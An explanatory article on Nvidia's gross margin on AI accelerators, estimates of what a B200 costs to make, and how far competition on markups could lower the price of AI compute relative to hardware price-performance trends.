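# Nvidia's markup and the future price of AI compute

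## What Nvidia's chips cost to make, what they sell for, and how fast compute gets cheaper

The American company Nvidia designs AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models, and sells more of them than any other firm. Its accelerators are called GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because the design began in video games. People in the field call the processing these chips supply "compute", and they watch its price closely because developers have made models more capable largely by using more of it.

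Nvidia charges several times what its chips cost to make. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, nearly all of it from data-centre products, and kept 74.8% of that after paying for the goods it sold. Forecasts of AI progress often assume that hardware performance per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. But if most of today's price is margin, competitors could in principle force Nvidia to charge less for the same chip, and the price of compute could then fall further than hardware trends suggest.

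### From margin to price

Gross margin, written m, is the share of the selling price left after the cost of the goods sold. If a product sells for P and costs C, then m = (P − C) / P, and rearranging gives

price = cost / (1 − m)

The markup is the gap between the two.

| Gross margin (m) | Price as a multiple of cost | Price of a product that costs $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $50 |
| 75% | 4 | $100 |
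| 80% | 5 | $125 |

The higher the margin already is, the more each additional point raises the price. For a given production cost, an increase in margin from 75% to 80% raises the price by a quarter, so a small disagreement about Nvidia's margin implies a large one about its markup. A fall from 75% to 50% would halve the price.

Production cost here means what Nvidia pays its suppliers to make one accelerator. It excludes research, software and overheads, which accountants also don't deduct when calculating gross margin. According to NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, the company spent 8.6% of its revenue on research and development. In the October 2026 quarter, its total operating expenses were $9.2 billion and its operating income was $77.5 billion, two thirds of revenue. So chip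 design costs account for only a small part of the gap between price and production cost.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, after inflation. Putting the formula for price into it gives

performance / price = (performance / cost) × (1 − m)

A buyer gets more compute per dollar when engineers make chips faster at the same production cost or when Nvidia accepts a thinner margin, so a change in the price of compute over time can reflect either or both.

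### What a B200 costs to make

Nvidia does not publish the production cost of any single chip, so outsiders have to estimate it by adding up the costs of the parts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did this for the B200, a chip of the Blackwell generation that Nvidia began shipping in late 2024. Its *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the total at about $6,400, broken down as follows.

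| Part | Estimated cost | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 | 192 GB at $14 to $17 per GB |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of its supplier's packaging revenue, spread over 4.5 to 5.0 million units |
| Packaging failures | about $1,000 (range $420 to $1,700) | 65% to 95% of packages pass testing |
| Logic dies | $900 | two dies of about 800 mm², from wafers at $17,000 each |
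| Other parts | roughly $500 (the remainder) | power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing |

The logic dies, which do the computing, are among the cheapest components. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on 12-inch wafers, each with room for a little over 60 dies this large. Epoch AI assumed that between 40% and 70% of them work, most likely 60%, which gives nearly 40 good dies per wafer at around $450 each, or $900 for the pair. High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy, costs about three times as much. At $15 per gigabyte, 192 GB comes to $2,880. That price will change. By Epoch AI's count, memory rose from 52% to 63% of component spending across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips between early 2024 and late 2025.

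Packaging joins the dies and memory into one unit. If a unit fails its test, the manufacturer can't recover the dies and memory inside, so their cost is spread across the units that pass. At an 80% pass rate, the dies and memory cost $4,750 per working chip instead of $3,800, which accounts for the extra $1,000 or so.

The packaging charge is the least certain of the large cost items. No public source gives it, so Epoch AI estimated it from TSMC's revenue. It took the revenue from advanced packaging, estimated how much of that Nvidia pays, and divided by the number of Blackwell chips. Nvidia's share of packaging capacity is public, but its share of packaging revenue is not. Epoch AI allowed for the revenue share being up to 1.3 times the capacity share, because Nvidia's packages are unusually complex.

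Because many of the inputs were uncertain, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each input a range of plausible values, drew one value at random from each range, added up the cost, and repeated this many times. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports an uncertainty range of $5,700 to $7,300, based on the spread of the totals. The estimate covers only the accelerator module and excludes research, software, the network that connects the chips, and the data centre around them.

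Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that a B200 would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At a production cost of $6,400, the gross margin would be 79% to 84%, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The cost is also an estimate, and nobody outside Nvidia has the invoices that would narrow the range of possible margins. Pairing the highest cost with the lowest price gives a margin of 76%, and pairing the lowest cost with the highest price gives 86%, so the chip could sell for four to seven times its production cost.

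The chip appears to earn a higher margin than the company as a whole, mostly because Nvidia sells few bare chips. Buyers usually get Blackwell GPUs on boards, in trays or in whole racks, along with processors, cables and switches that probably carry lower margins. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip that costs $6,400 to make for $35,000, and adds other equipment that costs it $5,000 and sells for $10,000. The bundle costs $11,400, sells for $45,000 and earns a margin of about 75%. The figures for the extra equipment are invented, but they show that a small amount of lower-margin equipment is enough to bring the chip's margin down to the company's. The company-wide figure also includes other products, such as gaming cards, and the cost of writing down unsold stock.

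Nvidia's own accounts support the explanation. Its gross margin fell from 75.0% in fiscal 2025 to 71.1% in fiscal 2026. Nvidia attributed the decline to the move from boards of the previous Hopper generation to full Blackwell data-centre systems, and to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s, a chip for the Chinese market. The charge equals about two points of margin. But write-downs of stock lowered the margin by 2.3 points in fiscal 2025 and 2.6 points in fiscal 2026, so the change in products must have caused most of the decline. By the last quarter of fiscal 2026 the margin was back at 75.0%. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* attributes the recovery to a better mix of products and lower costs as Blackwell production grew.

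Nvidia's company-wide gross margin of 75%, which means a price of four times cost, is the safer number for most purposes because it comes from published accounts and covers what customers actually buy. The 80% figure applies to the accelerator alone.

### How fast a dollar buys more

The most recent measure of the trend weights each chip by how much money buyers spent on it. Epoch AI took 24 accelerators for which it had both sales and prices, from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 it added up the computing performance of all the units sold and divided by all the dollars spent:

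performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) / Σ (price × units)

Performance is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same performance. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover only the chip.

On this measure, price-performance grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The growth was uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, because buyers concentrated their spending on one product, the Hopper-generation H100, which made up more than four fifths of spending at the end of 2023. Then Blackwell arrived, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year. By the last quarter of 2025, nearly four fifths of spending was going to two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300. The GB300 gives 2.3 times as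 much performance per dollar as an H100.

This growth rate is uncertain because it is based on only twelve quarters, with one change of chip generation in the middle. The first and last quarters alone imply about 40% a year, and the fitted line is steeper because of the quarters in between. A longer comparison gives a similar rate to the fitted line, which is some reassurance. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain in price-performance over nine years, or a little under 50% a year.

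Some of the measured gain comes from price changes alone. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Together with general inflation, that drop raised the chip's performance per dollar by a quarter with no change in the hardware. Epoch AI used a single price for every other product, so the series misses later discounts. It also relies on peak speeds from specification sheets, but software, memory and networking determine how much of that speed a user gets.

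Older estimates put the rate of improvement lower. In 2022 Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had released between 2006 and 2021, and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or rose about 33% a year. Among the 26 models that researchers used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, though with so few chips the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded at the time that a doubling time below two years was implausible. Its newer central estimate is below two years, although the interval around it, 1.4 to 2.3 years, extends above two.

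The two studies measure slightly different things. The earlier one counted each chip model once, regardless of how many people bought it, included gaming cards, and used speed at 32-bit precision. AI developers have since moved to shorter number formats, and chip designers have added circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use.

Forecasters often use a rate between these two, about 1.4-fold a year. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used 1.38-fold a year (0.14 orders of magnitude) to estimate how fast hardware loses value. They took this rate from Epoch AI's earlier research on 32-bit performance and noted that including gains from shorter number formats would make it faster. Rahman (2024) found a lower rate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*.

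People usually compare these rates with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison is loose because Moore's law doesn't cover price.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022: all 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 33% |
| Cottier and colleagues: rate for ageing hardware | 2.15 years | 38% |
| Epoch AI, 2022: GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 40% |
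| Moore's law | 2 years | 41% |
| Epoch AI, 2026: chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 49% |

The 1.4-fold rate is about the same as Moore's law, a doubling every two years. The broad 2022 trend is slower, and the 2026 series is faster, though not by enough to rule out a two-year doubling. Small differences compound, so after five years a dollar buys 5.4 times as much compute if growth is 1.4-fold a year, and 7.3 times as much if it is 1.49-fold.

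### Cost or price

The 2026 series uses two kinds of price. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI entered what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin. Google and Amazon design accelerators (TPUs and Trainium, respectively) mainly for their own data centres and did not sell them in the years the series covers, so Epoch AI entered what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Those prices are still above production cost. Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished TPUs, seems to earn a gross margin of around 60%, so a chip that costs it $1,000 goes to Google for about $2,500.

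Epoch AI acknowledges that this favors TPUs and Trainium over Nvidia's chips. The choice is defensible if the aim is to record what each chip's owner paid, but it means the average would rise if spending moved from Nvidia to Google's TPUs, even in a year when no chip improved. The comparison will also change because Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, who will presumably pay more than Google does.

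Cottier and colleagues had the same problem in 2024 when they estimated the cost of the hardware used to train leading models. They could look up purchase prices for GPUs, but no TPU had ever had one, so they made a low and a high estimate for each TPU. For the low one, they scaled down the manufacturing cost of an H100 to match the TPU's performance, and left out research and Broadcom's part in the work. The high one was what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for. For the TPU v4, a version from 2021, the estimates were $2,203 and $12,119. Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two numbers, and got $5,176. Their final estimates for all four TPU versions they considered were between $5,000 and $5,500.

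That was a reasonable compromise between two bad options, though probably somewhat high. Epoch AI has since estimated that Google paid about $3,400 for a TPU v4. The choice affected the results. The study put the hardware and energy for training at $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But the GPT-4 figure includes Nvidia's full margin and the Gemini figure relies on the compromise value, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which model took more computing. Across all 41 models, the cost of training grew 2.4-fold a year. Excluding the models with TPU estimates raised that to about 2.9-fold, but also cut the sample to 22.

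Chips can also be valued at rental prices. Cottier and colleagues repeated the exercise using cloud companies' hourly rates for every chip instead of purchase prices. The costs came out about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Valuing some chips at purchase prices and others at rental prices is riskier, because a change in who uses which chip can then look like a change in what computing costs.

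The right measure for a forecast depends on whose costs are being forecast. A forecast of the budget of a laboratory that buys from Nvidia should use Nvidia's price, while Google pays much closer to the cost of production. Estimating how far prices could fall requires both figures, because competition could remove at most the difference between them. Nvidia's yearly and latest quarterly margins have stayed between 71% and 75% since fiscal 2025, so its prices have moved roughly in step with its costs over that period. A forecaster who extends the price trend at the same rate assumes, explicitly or not, that prices and costs will keep moving together.

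## The case that a lower markup would make compute much cheaper

Forecasters who expect a lower markup to make compute much cheaper start from how large the markup is. At a 75% gross margin, competition could in principle remove up to three quarters of the price without anyone improving the chip. Engineers would need several years to make compute that much cheaper through better hardware.

Because price equals cost / (1 − m), a fall in the margin from m to n at the same production cost lowers the price by a factor of

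factor = (1 − n) / (1 − m)

To express this as time, suppose ordinary progress multiplies price-performance by g each year. After t years the gain is g^t, and setting that equal to the factor gives

t = ln(factor) / ln(g)

| Fall in gross margin | Factor | Years of progress at 1.4x a year | Years at 1.49x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 60% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 75% to 50% | 2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 75% to zero | 4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
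| 80% to zero | 5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 90% to zero | 10 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

A gross margin of zero is only a lower limit, since a company that sold at production cost couldn't pay its engineers. But Nvidia could get much closer to it. In the October 2026 quarter it spent about $29 billion on the goods it sold and $9.2 billion on operating expenses. Had it sold the same goods at half the price, it would still have kept a third of its revenue as operating income. It would have broken even at about a third of the actual price, with a gross margin of 24%.

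### How large a gain forecasters expect

The largest claim comes from Foyle, a user of the online forum LessWrong. Foyle argued that scarcity was distorting Nvidia's prices, and that performance per dollar would rise about tenfold if the chips became commodities. Foyle cited a press report of margins between 80% and 90%, and put the cost of manufacturing an H100 at $3,500, against a price of about $30,600, almost nine times as much.

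A tenfold price cut would require a margin at the top of that range to fall to zero. If the margin started at 80%, the price could fall at most fivefold. Another user replied that the press figure might cover only the bare die, before packaging and testing, and that it left out research. The same user cited Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2024, which show $61 billion of revenue and $17 billion of costs, or a price of about 3.6 times cost. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, had a gross margin of about 48% in 2023 and made almost no operating profit. So a gross margin near 50% can leave little profit for a chip designer with fewer sales to cover its research costs.

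Foyle was commenting on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), which extends a curve of computing price-performance since 1900 to project a gain of roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with tenfold for a steady exponential. Its author defended the curve partly by arguing that chip prices could fall quickly even if chip speeds did not rise nearly as fast. Even on Foyle's figures, removing the whole markup would give only a tenfold gain, so the remaining hundredfold would have to come from elsewhere.

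A more careful version puts the gain at fourfold. It comes from romeo, one of the writers of the AI 2027 scenario, in the discussion of Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). That LessWrong post predicts that training compute will grow much more slowly once AI companies can no longer keep raising their spending. The forecast by romeo runs to 2045 and assumes that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before then. It has three parts:

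- Performance per unit of chip area grows 1.25x a year, mostly because manufacturers fit more transistors into the same area.
- Manufacturing gets about 5% cheaper each year.
- Nvidia's margin gradually disappears, which gives a "4x one-time gain".

A fourfold gain from lower margins, spread over 20 years, is about 1.07x a year. Multiplying the three rates gives 1.25 × 1.05 × 1.07, or about 1.4x a year, compared with 1.31x without the fall in margin. So romeo doesn't predict that compute will get cheaper faster than it has in the past, because the falling margin makes up for slower improvement in transistor density. Adding a fourfold gain on top of a 1.4x trend is a much stronger claim than romeo's.

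Nesov once suggested something similar on a smaller scale. Nesov estimated that price-performance was improving at about 1.5x a year, and thought that Nvidia's "giant margin", together with better packaging, might sustain that rate a little beyond 2030 before it dropped to 1.4x. A fall in margin from 75% to 50% would double price-performance, the same gain as ten years of improvement at 1.5x instead of 1.4x. Nesov didn't think this changed the overall picture, and later argued that the saving is proportionally smaller once the rest of the data centre's cost is included.

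### If spending stalls while factories keep producing

*Slowdown After 2028* calculates training compute as dollars spent multiplied by compute per dollar. Nesov estimates that the largest training systems were growing 3.55x a year, mainly because companies were spending more on them. If spending levels off, growth drops to 1.4x a year, the rate at which compute per dollar improves.

In the comments, romeo objected that this method depends on chip designers' profits, and proposed counting the physical supply instead:

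training compute = performance per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips used in the run × training time

With training time held fixed, romeo's annual growth rates for the following three years were 1.35x for chip efficiency, 1.65x for production and 1.5x for the share that one developer uses. Together they give a little over 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's figure. The same rates appear in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production at first. Wafers were not yet scarce, because AI accelerators had used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Dean expected wafer supply to become the limit after 2027 and slow production growth to about 1.25x a year.

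The methods give different growth rates once spending stalls. The share of chips used in one run can't grow forever, so romeo set its growth to zero. For annual growth, romeo's median guesses were 1.3x in production and 1.2x in chip efficiency, which multiply to 1.56x, compared with Nesov's 1.4x. According to romeo, the rates differ because Nesov's method holds margins constant, when stalled spending should make them collapse.

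If buyers spend the same amount every year and receive 1.56 times as much compute, the price per unit must fall by a factor of 1.56 a year. If the production cost per unit falls by a factor of only 1.4 a year, the share of the price that covers production, 1 − m, must grow by a factor of 1.56 / 1.4, or about 11% a year. A margin that starts at 75% would then fall to 57% after five years and reach zero after about 13. This is slower than a collapse, but by the end compute would be a quarter of the price it would have been at a 75% margin.

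This version of the argument doesn't depend on a rival designing a better chip, because Nvidia would have to cut prices to sell what its suppliers could make. Its weak point is the assumption that production keeps growing by 30% a year while customers' budgets stay flat. TSMC and the memory makers build factories in response to orders, and Nvidia could order less. A glut is most plausible in the first few years, when factories planned during the boom are still opening. And romeo conceded that margins probably don't explain the whole difference between the two methods.

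Nesov doubted that worldwide chip supply is much of a guide to what one company can afford to put into a training system, but accepted that the largest companies would gradually get richer. Nesov's and romeo's growth estimates ended up close, at about 1.55x a year from 2028 to 2045. Nesov multiplied 1.1x for spending by 1.4x for price-performance, while romeo multiplied 1.3x for production by 1.2x for efficiency. Nesov's estimate doesn't depend on a fall in the margin, so their agreement on the total isn't evidence that the margin will fall.

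Another commenter under the post expected most of Nvidia's margin to disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of a data centre full of its GPUs by 30% to 60%. A buyer would then get 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute for the same money, the same gain as one to three years of progress at 1.4x a year.

### What companies with their own chips pay

Google and Amazon already get accelerators without paying Nvidia's margin, so their costs give some idea of what compute would cost with a lower markup. Epoch AI compared the performance per dollar of the chips companies bought in the last quarter of 2025, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

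| Chip | Owner or seller | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.9 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.4 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.3 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.8 |

The TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best product in the table. Together, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for about 5% of the quarter's spending but 11% of the computing performance.

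Markup could explain much of this gap. Google pays only Broadcom's margin, apparently around 60%. If the GB300 earns the roughly 80% that Epoch AI estimated for the B200, selling it at a 60% margin would halve its price and raise its score from 2.3 to 4.7, slightly better than Trainium2 and about four fifths of the TPU's score. If it instead earns Nvidia's company-wide margin of 75%, the same change would raise the score to 3.7. On these assumptions, Nvidia's hardware is not far behind Google's in what it delivers per dollar of production cost, and a price cut alone could give buyers most of Google's advantage.

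As Epoch AI warns, the scores make the custom chips look better than they are, because their prices are close to cost and Nvidia's are not. The scores also leave out what Google and Amazon spend on designing the chips and the margin they charge when renting them out. A customer whose software runs poorly on a TPU won't get near its peak speed.

A dispute in the comments on the 2023 LessWrong post shows how much these choices matter. The author originally ranked Google's TPU v5e ahead of Nvidia's GPUs, using a price of $4,730 based partly on what Google charged to rent the chip. After another user pointed out that the H100 was much faster in an 8-bit number format, the author recalculated and put the H100 ahead by about 55%. But the H100 figure was a peak speed that assumes half the numbers in a calculation are zeros and the chip can skip them. Without that assumption, the H100's speed halves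 and the TPU leads by about 28%.

Spending on whole servers is a useful check because it includes more than the chip. Dean estimated that in 2024 Google spent $22,000 on AI servers for each H100's worth of computing performance it added, while Microsoft, which bought almost entirely from Nvidia, spent $39,000. Dean attributed Google's advantage to its TPUs. The estimates are rough and also rely on peak performance. Dean expected the gap to shrink in 2025, to $20,000 for Google and $23,000 for Microsoft, as Nvidia's customers moved to newer chips. The 2024 figures support the view that a company can save a lot by avoiding Nvidia's margin, but the saving depends heavily on which generations of chip are compared.

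### Whether rising margins have hidden falling costs

Nvidia's margin used to be much lower. It was 57.9% in the quarter that ended in July 2016 (NVIDIA, 2017) and had reached 61.9% by January 2018, which NVIDIA (2018) described as a record. For the year to January 2020 it was 62.0%, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2020 Results*. The large increase came with the AI boom. NVIDIA's *Q4FY23 CFO Commentary* records a dip to 53.6% in the quarter to October 2022, and its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* reports a margin of 76.0% just over a year later.

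| Period | Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2016 | 57.9% | 2.4 |
| Year to January 2020 | 62.0% | 2.6 |
| Quarter to October 2022 | 53.6% | 2.2 |
| Quarter to January 2023 | 63.3% | 2.7 |
| Quarter to January 2024 | 76.0% | 4.2 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |

If Nvidia raised its markup while its chips improved, then buyers received only part of the improvement, and measured prices understate how fast production costs fell. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

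performance / cost = (performance / price) / (1 − m)

Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016. Over the same period, production cost as a share of price (1 − m) fell from 0.421 to about 0.25, a factor of 1.68, so performance per dollar of production cost rose about 62-fold (37 × 1.68). That is 1.58x a year over nine years, compared with 1.49x a year for performance per dollar of price. A forecaster could therefore argue that buyers will see the 1.58x rate if the margin stops rising. If the margin also returned to its 2016 level, buyers would get a further 1.68x gain, equal to about a year and a half of progress at 1.4x a year.

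The correction is probably too large, because the company-wide margin covered a different mix of products in 2016. Even in the quarter to January 2020, data-centre products brought in only $968 million of Nvidia's $3.1 billion revenue, less than gaming cards did. By the quarter to July 2026, they brought in $89.0 billion of $96.2 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). If accelerators had earned a 75% margin all along and everything else about 56%, the company-wide margin in early 2020 would have been close to the 62% that Nvidia reported. The company-wide margin could therefore have risen mostly because Nvidia sold more accelerators, with little change in the markup on each one. The published accounts don't show how much that markup changed, so the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to the full 1.68x, or somewhat more if the GB300 earns 80%.

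The size of the correction also depends on the trend's starting date. Starting from the dip in October 2022 would give a correction of nearly 1.9x, while starting in January 2024 would give none, because the margin has since returned to about the same level. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect prices to improve faster than a trend fitted only to data since 2024, unless the margin falls.

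## The case that the gain is small and comes only once

Sceptics accept that Nvidia's margin is large, but argue that it can fall only once. They also argue that AI companies pay for whole data centres, and that Nvidia's profit is a smaller share of that cost than of a chip's price. Nesov made both points in the comments under *Slowdown After 2028*, replying to romeo's objection that the post held margins constant.

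### A single price cut against 22 years of growth

Nesov's growth rate of 3.55x a year comes from comparing how many arithmetic operations per second three generations of training systems can perform.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | All-in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | $4bn to $5bn |
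| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22bn to $28bn |

Speed rose roughly 160-fold in four years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a similar rate, at 3.3x a year.

The cost of the largest system rose 2.35x a year between 2024 and 2026. At that pace a system would cost $140bn in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770bn in 2030, which Nesov thought companies probably couldn't pay unless AI became much more capable first. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that at 1.4x a year, once spending has levelled off, would take

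ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) = 22.6 years

or until about 2050.

To see how much of this delay a lower markup could remove, Nesov broke down the cost of a system with 100,000 H100s.

| Item | Cost per H100 |
|---|---|
| Server | $33,800 |
| Networking within groups of 1,024 chips | $8,200 |
| Extra networking to join the groups | $2,000 |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling | $5,000 |
| Total | $49,000 |

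Nesov then assumed that 90% of the server's price was margin, far more than Nvidia's accounts show. Removing all of it would save about $30,400 per chip, or 62% of the total. Nesov rounded this to "maybe 60% at most" and estimated that it would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. That estimate falls between the results for 60% and 62%. Cutting the total by 60% multiplies compute per dollar by 2.5, which saves ln(2.5) / ln(1.4) = 2.7 years, and cutting it by 62% saves 2.9 years. Even then, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive in about 2048 instead of 2050.

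The saving could exceed 60%, because Nesov assumed no saving on networking, much of which Nvidia also sells. But the assumed 90% margin on the server is high enough to make up for this. At a 75% margin, the saving on the server would be 52% of the total, worth 2.2 years.

Nesov added that cheaper chips wouldn't lead AI companies to spend less. A company with $140bn to spend in 2028 would buy a larger system. If the margin fell before then, the extra compute would arrive in the 2020s, and the slowdown afterwards would look even sharper. Companies would still reach any given amount of compute in the 2030s or 2040s earlier than at the old margin.

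Future budgets affected Nesov's forecast more than margins did. In the same discussion, Nesov supposed that by 2050 the largest AI companies could invest three times $140bn a year and put two years of that into one training system, for a total of $840bn, six times the 2028 figure. A sixfold increase equals 5.3 years of growth at 1.4x a year, and Nesov moved the date of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045.

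### Nvidia's share of a data centre's cost

A price cut on Nvidia's products lowers the cost of a data centre only in proportion to their share of it. If that share is s, and Nvidia's margin falls from m to n, the same money buys more compute by a factor of

factor = 1 / (1 − s × (m − n) / (1 − n))

When s is 1, this reduces to the formula for the chip alone. If the margin falls to zero, the buyer saves s × m, which is Nvidia's gross profit as a share of the all-in cost.

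Builders measure a data centre by the electric power it needs, so people usually quote its cost per gigawatt. In reply to romeo's figure of a fourfold gain, Nesov estimated that Nvidia's margin was only about 25% of a data centre's cost. Nesov cited the research firm SemiAnalysis for $22bn of Nvidia products per gigawatt, out of $34bn of computing equipment and about $50bn in total. But at a 75% margin, Nvidia's gross profit on $22bn is $16.5bn, which is 33% of the total. Nesov's 25% would require a margin of 57%. The 25% is a better estimate of what competition might realistically remove, since Nesov didn't expect the margin to reach zero. A fall in the margin from 75% to 42% would save the buyer a quarter of the total cost.

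Nvidia's newest products take a larger share of the cost of a data centre. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in August 2026, the company put its "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt at $18bn for Hopper, $25bn for Blackwell and $40bn for Vera Rubin, which it had just begun shipping. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $60bn, up from about $30bn five years earlier. At a 75% margin, Nvidia would make a gross profit of $30bn on $40bn of sales, equal to half the full cost. If the margin fell to 50%, Nvidia's products would cost $20bn and the data centre about $40bn, a third less than at the 75% margin. At zero margin, the data centre would cost about $30bn, or half as much as at 75%.

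The $40bn is what Nvidia could earn from a customer who bought the full range, and Nvidia did not present it as an average of actual sales. The range includes processors, several kinds of networking and a separate accelerator that generates text very quickly, which comes from Nvidia's partnership with the chip company Groq. Huang expected the vast majority of data centres not to use the Groq chips. The $60bn is also a round number, and later in the call Huang spoke of "$50 billion data centers".

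Estimates from the brokerage Bernstein are lower. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein put a gigawatt of Blackwell systems at about $35bn. GPUs made up 39% of this, networking 13%, and mechanical and electrical equipment nearly a third. At a gross margin of about 70%, Nvidia's gross profit was 29% of the total. Bernstein calculated that if Nvidia's margin were 50%, the same money would buy almost 19% more racks. The formula above gives about the same result.

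| Estimate | Nvidia's share of all-in cost | Gain if margin falls to 50% | Gain if margin falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Blackwell (70% margin) | about 41% | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| SemiAnalysis figures cited by Nesov | 44% | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| NVIDIA, Vera Rubin | up to 67% | 1.5x | 2x |
| Chip alone | 100% | 2x | 4x |

In June 2026, Bernstein estimated the cost of a Vera Rubin data center at $47.3bn per gigawatt, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The racks accounted for $32.3bn, and buildings, power and cooling for the other $15bn. So the complete racks, including storage and other parts that Nvidia doesn't make, cost less than the $40bn that Nvidia hoped to earn. Part of the gap may exist because Bernstein counted all the power a site uses, and assumed that the racks use 78% of it. Per gigawatt used by the racks alone, its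 figures become $41bn for the racks and $61bn in all, almost exactly the same as Nvidia's. Either way, the racks make up 68% of the cost. Nvidia's own share must be lower because it doesn't make everything in them, so the gains of 1.5x and 2x are best read as upper estimates.

金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports that Bernstein has since cut its estimate of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack from $9.1m to $7.52m, mostly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage. Bernstein now puts the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity at $39.5bn with Vera Rubin and $34.6bn, only 12% less, with Jalapeño, a custom accelerator that OpenAI designed. Chip prices differ by much more, but 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) notes that the gap narrows considerably once the rest of the data centre is included. Cost per gigawatt doesn't measure compute per dollar, though, because one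 chip may do far more work than another with the same power.

### Chips need replacing before buildings do

These shares all come from construction costs, which understate the importance of chips over time because a company replaces its servers after a few years but can keep the building much longer. Epoch AI allows for this in a cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre with Blackwell systems. The model counts 24% of the price of servers and networking as a cost each year, but only 13% of the price of the building. Both rates include the cost of capital.

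These rates give an annual capital cost of about $10.2bn when applied to the SemiAnalysis figures that Nesov cited. Nvidia's gross profit accounts for 39% of that, compared with 33% of the construction cost. Adding electricity brings Nvidia's share back down to between 34% and 37%, since electricity would cost about $0.6bn a year on Epoch AI's assumptions, or $1.3bn at the higher price that Bernstein used.

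The gain is larger for a company that puts new chips into an existing building. Nesov expected this to become common in the 2030s, once the power and cooling needs of new hardware stop changing so much. Nvidia already plans to do this at a site it has secured from SoftBank Energy, where OpenAI will use 4.25 gigawatts of capacity at first. Nvidia expects the site to go through several generations of chips over 20 years. With the building in place, the relevant cost is the $34bn of computing equipment, of which Nvidia receives $22bn, or 65%. Removing a 75% margin would then give a gain of 1.9x instead of 1.5x. So removing a given margin would give the largest gain in the 2030s, when Nesov expects growth in compute to depend mainly on prices.

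### What the gain is worth in time

How much time a lower price saves depends on how fast compute is growing anyway.

| Gain in compute per all-in dollar | Time saved at 3.55x a year | Time saved at 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2 months | 0.5 years |
| 1.5x | 4 months | 1.2 years |
| 2x | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| 4x (chip alone) | 13 months | 4.1 years |

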